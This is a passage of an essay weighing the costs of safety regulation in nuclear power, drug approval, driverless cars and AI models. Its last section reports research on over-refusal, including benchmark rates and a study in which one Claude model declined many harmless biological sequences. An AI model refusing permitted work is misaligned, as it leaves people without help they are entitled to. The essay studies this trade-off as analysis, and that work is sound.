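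Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many lives working reactors had saved. To estimate how many people died because of safety rules, one would also need to know how many more reactors utilities would have built without the rules, and what those reactors would have replaced. Many of the cancelled plants had become unnecessary when demand slowed, so it would be wrong to blame the rules for all the coal Americans burned afterwards.

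Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied a clearer case, because the German government closed reactors that already existed. It shut eight soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and planned to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists used hourly data to predict how much each power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The version they published in 2022 estimated a lower total cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still attributed most of it to air pollution.

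These deaths have to be weighed against deaths from nuclear accidents. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the Chernobyl disaster would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. On Markandya and Wilkinson's figures, a hundred large reactors that replaced coal would save about 19,000 lives a year, so only more than one Chernobyl a year would cancel the benefit. If the reactors replaced gas, one Chernobyl every seven years would cancel it. Disasters on that scale have been far rarer than either rate.

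This comparison is a strong argument against closing a safe reactor and burning coal, but a much weaker one against any particular safety rule. The fire rule after Browns Ferry might have prevented a meltdown at modest cost, while another rule from the same decade might have achieved nothing. American reactors have had no meltdown since 1979, but that may be partly due to better training and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Deaths are also only part of the harm. More than 150,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, and Japanese officials attribute over 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Some of those people might have lived if officials had accepted slightly higher radiation doses and evacuated fewer patients from hospitals and nursing homes.

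Accidents also reduce the supply of nuclear power. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors, so the 1,100 deaths a year that Jarvis and his colleagues estimated resulted from a safety failure in Japan as well as from Germany's decision. In the United States, much of the new regulation that slowed construction was a response to Three Mile Island. If a cheap rule had prevented that accident, it might have saved the industry far more than it cost.

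### American reforms since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with bipartisan support. The act reduced the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews, and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order calling for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules and an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. He wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply data centres for AI.

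By late November 2026 the NRC had completed some of this work. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data and analysis from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes another rule, published on 3 November, that sets deadlines for hearings where the public or other parties challenge a licence. The most complex hearings must end within 18 months and the simplest within about six, whereas earlier ones often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings will also start before NRC staff finish their technical review. This is probably the easiest reform to defend, because it leaves safety standards unchanged and disputes like the one over Seabrook cost least when settled early.

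The proposal to abolish ALARA is more controversial. It would keep the current dose limits and add a "graded approach", in which facilities take stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to requiring drivers to obey a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and also to go "as slow as reasonably achievable". The NRC (2026) said ALARA could add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. Michigan Public reported in August that the change could take effect early in 2027.

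The agency did not adopt the scientific argument, made by many of ALARA's opponents, that radiation below some level carries no risk. The order had told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, but it found too little evidence for such a level, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Lyman thinks the NRC's own model counts against its proposal, because if every dose carries some risk, allowing higher doses to save money will cause some additional cancers.

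Nieh expects few changes at existing reactors but thinks clearer rules will help companies design shielding and choose materials for new ones. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Both could be right if most of the savings come from less paperwork and clearer rules, but if companies save mainly by using less shielding, some people will receive higher doses.

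Two other parts of the proposal would directly allow more radiation in some circumstances. A worker could receive 10 rem in one year with special permission, as long as the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. That total equals five years at the ordinary limit, but it is two and a half times the five-year limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends. Caffrey said she would accept 10 rem occasionally but not every year. The NRC also wants to raise its standard for radioactive emissions, which is based on the yearly dose to a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site, from 10 to 25 millirem. The new standard would still be a quarter of the public limit.

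Some experts would prefer to repair ALARA. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to keep the principle and define "reasonable" more clearly, though she told McDermott that the graded approach might work as well. If the NRC published a price per person-rem that inspectors had to follow, much of the uncertainty Nieh complains about would disappear, and operators would still have to make cheap improvements.

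The NRC has also moved to reduce independent scrutiny. On 17 November it published a rule that would limit its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, mostly to reviews that the law requires. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected saving at $390,058 a year, at a 7% discount rate. A company that owed $5.3 billion on a delayed reactor at 10% interest would pay more than three times that saving in interest every day. The rule may also save time, but the money alone is a poor reason to reduce independent review.

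Critics also worry about the evidence the NRC will now accept from other departments. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA, rewritten its internal safety and environmental rules, and shared the new rules with reactor companies before the public saw them, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. Opponents of the October rule said data from those departments' projects might be classified or come from reactors with weaker containment than the NRC requires. The NRC replied that it would still review every commercial design independently.

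Those reviews need experienced staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. With fewer experts and stricter deadlines, the NRC may have to choose between missing a deadline and approving a design it does not fully understand.

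## Medicines and driverless cars: the cost of waiting for proof

A regulator who does not yet understand a product can wait for more evidence. Much of the delay in building reactors came from rules that changed during construction, but a new medicine or driverless car may be finished and working while its maker is still trying to prove it safe. If it does turn out to be safe, an earlier release would have saved some of the people who died in the meantime.

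### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by withholding a good one. With the same amount of evidence, a stricter test makes the first error less common and the second more common.

Suppose 100 new drugs reach a regulator, 50 of them good and 50 harmful. Each harmful drug would kill 200 people a year. Each good drug would save 1,000 people a year if it treats a deadly disease, but only 20 if it treats a mild one. The table uses invented figures to compare two tests.

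| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Good drugs withheld | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful drugs approved | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths a year from both errors, deadly disease | 5 × 1,000 + 10 × 200 = 7,000 | 20 × 1,000 + 1 × 200 = 20,200 |
| Deaths a year from both errors, mild disease | 5 × 20 + 10 × 200 = 2,100 | 20 × 20 + 1 × 200 = 600 |

The strict test leads to almost three times as many deaths as the lenient one when the disease is deadly, and less than a third as many when it is mild. Choosing the right test therefore requires knowing what happens to untreated patients. Officials who fear blame may choose the strict test however deadly the disease is, because the victims of a delay are hard to identify.

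A longer trial can reduce both errors, but it takes time. Suppose that with one more year of testing, the regulator would withhold only two good drugs for the deadly disease and approve only one harmful one. Its errors would then lead to 2,200 deaths a year, 4,800 fewer than under the lenient test. But during the extra year, patients would go without the 45 good drugs that the lenient test would have approved. Even after subtracting the people whom the ten harmful drugs would have killed, the delay would lead to 43,000 more deaths, and the better decisions would take nine years to save that many lives. If doctors could spot the harmful drugs in use and stop prescribing them, it would take even longer to make up for the delay.

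### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Four years later, Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, separately linked it to missing or severely shortened limbs in newborns. It injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

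In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide. A 1938 law required it to give the FDA evidence that the drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete, and grew more worried after reading British reports of nerve damage. The company eventually withdrew its application.

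While it waited, Richardson-Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The law allowed this as research, though many of the doctors kept poor records or didn't tell patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as show that it was safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Researchers generally had to get patients' consent. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and the old safety rule had already kept it off the American market. The scandal therefore supports Kelsey's caution and the new controls on research much more strongly than it supports the effectiveness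 requirement, which later caused most of the argument over the law.

### Fewer drugs, and later ones

Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied seat belts, examined the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the size of the drug market before 1962, Peltzman predicted that close to 40 a year would still have appeared without the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs away from patients. Overall, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs would have.

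Other economists objected that too much else had changed. The number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was already falling when Congress acted. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins questioned in 1975 whether Peltzman's data could show what the missing drugs were worth. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If a threefold fall would have happened in the United States anyway, the American rules account for a further halving, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had also started reviewing the safety of new drugs after thalidomide.

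Peltzman's claim about useless drugs has held up less well. He relied heavily on what doctors chose to prescribe, but a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, because many patients recover anyway. After 1962 the FDA had scientists review the drugs it had accepted since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

Critics also complained about delay. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain in 1973 and found that drugs sold in both countries had usually reached British patients first, a pattern known as the drug lag. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug not yet available in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had prescribed it since 1970, but by the middle of the decade they had discovered that it could damage the eyes and the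 lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs later gave heart patients much the same benefit without that damage. The FDA was therefore right about practolol, but its slowness with the whole class of drugs probably did harm Americans who had heart attacks in the 1970s.

### Faster reviews and weaker proof

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. Review times fell by roughly half over the following decade. This is a useful test of the effect of delay alone, because the law sped up reviews without changing how much evidence companies had to provide.

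*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that quicker access to new drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Philipson and colleagues deliberately set the estimate of the harm high by attributing every withdrawal to faster reviews and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Their estimate of the benefit is less solid than it sounds, because they estimated a gain to companies and consumers of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years at $100,000 each, rather than counting patients who survived.

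Deadlines also seem to have changed how reviewers behaved. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to later need a serious new warning or leave the market. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than hurrying existing ones, and it is worrying that a nuclear regulator is losing staff while its deadlines get shorter.

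A regulator can also save time by accepting weaker proof. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, calculated how strong the proof should be for different diseases. The FDA normally allows a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of succeeding in a trial by luck. The paper weighed the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's usual standard.

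The drawback of a weaker standard appears when most candidate drugs don't work. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are effective and a trial of normal size has an 80% chance of detecting each one. Under the usual 2.5% limit on false positives, about eight effective drugs and two useless ones reach patients. With a 25% limit, the same trials would pass nearly all ten effective drugs, but also 22 or 23 useless ones. Doctors would then have more than 30 new drugs, most of them worthless, and no way to tell which ones work without further trials. A dying patient may reasonably accept those odds, but the weaker standard helps future patients only if testing continues after approval.

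### Why road tests cannot prove a car safe in advance

Deaths are much rarer in driving than among patients with a deadly disease, so a driverless car's safety is harder to measure than a drug's effect on survival. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

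The method is the one that gives 30,000 failure-free trials for a failure rate of one in 10,000. To have 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that cars no better than people would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. If *λ* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*λn*), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

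A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events.

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

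These are minimum distances, because even a very good car will sometimes be in a crash. A single death during the test would raise the first figure from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because there would be fewer deaths to count. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection is fair for the estimates in billions of miles, but the 275 million figure comes from an exact formula.

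Testers can show that a driverless car is unsafe much faster than they can show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average driver. Tests like these can keep the worst systems off the road. They are less useful for a car that passes, because it may still be somewhat better or worse than a human driver, and most of the evidence to settle that has to come from real traffic.

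### RAND's case for early release

Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, then compared, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes the 500 scenarios they ran, with different rates of adoption and improvement. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

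Very little of that benefit comes from the first cars. Suppose Americans have 35,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars do a fifth of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 700 lives a year, and if they are 75% safer, they save 5,250. Releasing the weaker cars five years before the better ones are ready saves 3,500 lives directly. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster once they are in use, because their makers learn from more miles. If early release brings the better cars forward by one year, they save 5,250 people in that year, more than the weaker cars would save in all five.

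Public anger over an early crash could instead lead regulators to delay the better cars. A delay of eight months would lead to as many deaths as the weaker cars had prevented. The argument for early release is strong if companies learn quickly and the public tolerates their mistakes. Waymo and Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time, provide some evidence on both points.

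### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't satisfy their test. In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because Kalra and Paddock's human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the early miles tested an earlier version.

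Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Using similar methods on the newer data, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury (about 3 instead of about 58). Waymo also does better on insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population.

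The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), not yet peer reviewed, draws on accounts of 736 crashes that driverless car companies had reported to the government. Companies must report even scrapes too small for a human driver to mention, so the study counts only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (margin of error 60% to 75%).

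How much safer Waymo's cars appear depends on which human drivers they are compared with. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The two methods give reductions of about 76% and 90%. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that counting miles does not make a comparison sound if the human benchmark comes from different conditions. Both methods show an improvement even though their benchmarks differ about fivefold, which is reassuring, but the exact size of the improvement remains in doubt.

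Empty cars also make Waymo look safer, because there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Nearly half the Waymos in the institute's sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the crashes of every driverless operator and found that someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers as a group.

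This evidence doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles the institute studied, but human drivers in those areas would have had only about 1.1 on average over the same distance. Average human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of also having no fatal crashes.

Some critics think average drivers are the wrong standard. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, calls the human standard much too low, and Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to relying on averages because a car can lower total harm while moving risk onto particular people or driving in ways that look negligent. The institute's figures can't rule out a higher risk for cyclists. Waymo cars collided with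 only three cyclists in its sample, so their true rate could be a third of the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's much larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, which makes the worst case unlikely.

### One crash and the end of Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival. In August 2023 Californian regulators allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the fire department complained that the cars got in its way. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

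On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's account of the crash did at least as much damage to the company as the crash. The motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to do so, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. In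 2024 it accepted a penalty from federal safety regulators for failing to report the crash fully.

That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Caution would almost certainly have set Cruise back less. Even if the company had kept its cars off the road for six months to correct how they behaved after a collision, it would have lost less driving than it did in the 14 months before General Motors gave up. A full report the day after the crash would have caused no delay. But the crash and suspension may only have hastened General Motors' decision, which it attributed to growing competition and the time and money the business would still need.

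The public anger that could have undone RAND's argument fell mostly on Cruise rather than on driverless cars as a whole. Waymo's driverless mileage still rose from 9.1 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, wants people to judge the technology by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but regulators depend on companies for most of those data, and they could not keep trusting Cruise's figures after its account of one crash left out the worst part.

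### What staged release achieves

Waymo began with few cars in one city and added miles and cities as its record grew. Drug companies similarly test a drug on larger groups in successive trials. In both fields, if a product is much worse than expected, this usually becomes clear while few people are using it.

At Kalra and Paddock's rates, a new driverless car that is ten times as dangerous as a human driver would injure about eight people in its first million miles, while an average driver would injure fewer than one. The company would know that something was badly wrong, and there would be only about a 10% chance that the car had already killed someone. A car that is 10% worse than a human driver is much harder to detect. Measuring its injury rate to within 10% takes about 384 injuries, or some 500 million miles of driving, but over that distance it would injure only about 40 more people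 than human drivers would. Staged release therefore tends to reveal more harmful faults sooner, and people can use the product while the evidence accumulates.

A staged rollout also keeps a local fault from affecting cars elsewhere. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A company loses this advantage if it sends new software to every car on the same night, so it has to stage its updates as well.

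A larger trial stage can take less time, because it needs a certain number of events, such as illnesses, rather than a certain number of years. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 44,000 volunteers either their COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo. The disease was spreading so fast that 170 of them fell ill with it within four months. Of those, 162 had received the placebo. Even so, doctors didn't learn that the vaccine could occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, until millions of people had received it.

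The later stages work only if somebody keeps records. Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide to 20,000 Americans and learned almost nothing, because many of the doctors involved were not really running a study. In West Germany, doctors identified the danger partly because the injuries were so unusual. If thalidomide had caused more miscarriages instead, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

Somebody must also be able to withdraw the product. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions on early signs of benefit, provided the company completes a further trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way. The further trial took until 2019 and found no benefit. The company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not remove it until 2023. Early approval can do more good than harm even with some mistakes of this kind, but this one took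 twelve years to correct. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department could halve Cruise's fleet within hours of a collision, and it stopped the cars three weeks after a much worse one.

Staged release protects people best when the harm grows with the number of users. A robotaxi can kill only the people around it, and a drug harms mainly those who take it. A smaller first group of customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test. To prevent that kind of failure, developers would have to limit what agents can reach during a test, then widen the agents' access slowly, the way Waymo added cities.

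## What safety measures cost in AI models

Releasing a product in stages takes its maker more time. Most safety work on an AI model also changes the model or the software around it, which can make the model less capable, more expensive to run or more likely to refuse a user's request. Researchers call these losses the alignment tax. The size of the tax varies greatly between safety measures, and many of the published figures come from the companies that sell the models.

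### Training a model to do what people ask

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At that stage it may respond to a question with five similar questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers then train it further to answer questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would rank highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The paper calls this drop in performance an "alignment tax". OpenAI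 greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original next-word training, which didn't make people like the answers any less.

Users gained far more than they lost. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. In tasks such as summarizing, where the model should use only the text it receives, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These are OpenAI's own figures, but bias among the judges is unlikely to explain such a strong preference.

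InstructGPT's training mainly rewarded helpful answers, so it could not show how also teaching a model to avoid harm would affect its performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that modest steps to align large models did not make them perform worse. To test training for both goals, Anthropic trained models on two sets of human choices, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In some conversations people picked the more helpful of two answers, and in others they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one.

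This training lowered small models' scores on a wide range of standard tests. In models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on questions given without worked examples and did not change their scores on questions given with them. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". They also found that the training improved the programming ability of models already specialised in code. They gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities.

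They did find a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. A scoring model that had learned only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at picking out harmless ones, and vice versa. This makes sense because "I can't help with that" is a harmless reply to any question but rarely a helpful one. Larger models were better at handling both goals. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reported a similar pattern in AI agents. Some smaller models seemed to stay safe by refusing bluntly, which made them much less useful, while the much larger Qwen3-235B-Instruct mostly avoided the trade-off.

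### The "safety tax" on reasoning

Newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested whether safety training damages this ability. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse 1,000 harmful questions. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, put a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used long reasoning. The table gives the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions.

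| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers.

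These figures may not apply to commercial models. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, and Huang and colleagues describe their method as a simplified version of what companies do. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss on it amounts to three fewer correct answers. The harmful questions also include some trivial ones, such as a request for a Spanish swear word.

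The drop in test scores also depended heavily on which model received which data. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only about one point on a graduate-level science test after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suspected the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so training on them did not disrupt the model's usual reasoning. The safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points with the same data and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. The training put LIMO well below the trade-off curve, since the original model did better on both measures.

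Later researchers followed up on the clue about familiar data. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model being trained writes its own examples of safe reasoning, and the paper reports a better balance of safety and reasoning across several tests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts with examples of safety reasoning and then rewards the model for answers that pass several automatic checks. Researchers rarely test their own methods as harshly as others do, but the number of different attempts suggests that crude training caused part of the large losses in 2025.

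Researchers disagree even about how to define the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. *SAVeR²* defines it as whatever reasoning ability a model loses in safety training, which may be none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other. The evidence better supports this view, because Huang and colleagues alone found losses from one point to more than thirty.

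Researchers at Huawei reported some counter-evidence in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026). Of the 32 models they tested, the three safest were all reasoning models. A finished product can therefore be both safe and good at reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether safety training made those models less capable, because nobody outside the companies can test the same models without it.

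### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and count how often the model refuses them.

Counting refusals takes some judgement, because a model can avoid a question without saying no. OR-Bench, a widely used set of such prompts, sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, in which the model offers something other than what the user asked for. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used one AI model to sort responses into these classes, counted both kinds of refusal, and checked the sorting on 270 responses with a model from another company. It also counted refusals of harmless tasks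 involving unpleasant material, such as translating an abusive message.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several ways of making a model safer by adjusting its internal activity while it answers. The main methods made models refuse harmless prompts more often, by 10 to 18 percentage points, on OR-Bench's hardest set and on a similar set called XSTest. The models lost little or nothing in general knowledge and mathematics, but they passed fewer tests of coding and using software tools.

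Rates of mistaken refusal on these test sets are much higher than most customers experience, because the test sets contain only awkward cases. If one real request in 200 resembles the prompts in a test set, and a model refuses 10% of those, it refuses 0.05% of all requests by mistake. People in some professions, however, make such requests routinely as part of their work, so they encounter mistaken refusals more often.

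*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of Anthropic's Claude models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. The difference on toxins could be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that, so Sonnet 5 turned away much more legitimate work with no clear gain in caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence, but it approved all the toxins and rejected only one sequence, which was harmless. These figures, which are not Anthropic's own, come from a single screening task, and a biologist asking for other kinds of help might see quite different rates.

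### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

Safety and usefulness conflict when the same answer helps both a defender and an attacker, however good the model's judgement is. Finding a security flaw, for example, is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing its hacking ability. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, but a criminal with the same model could have kept them secret.

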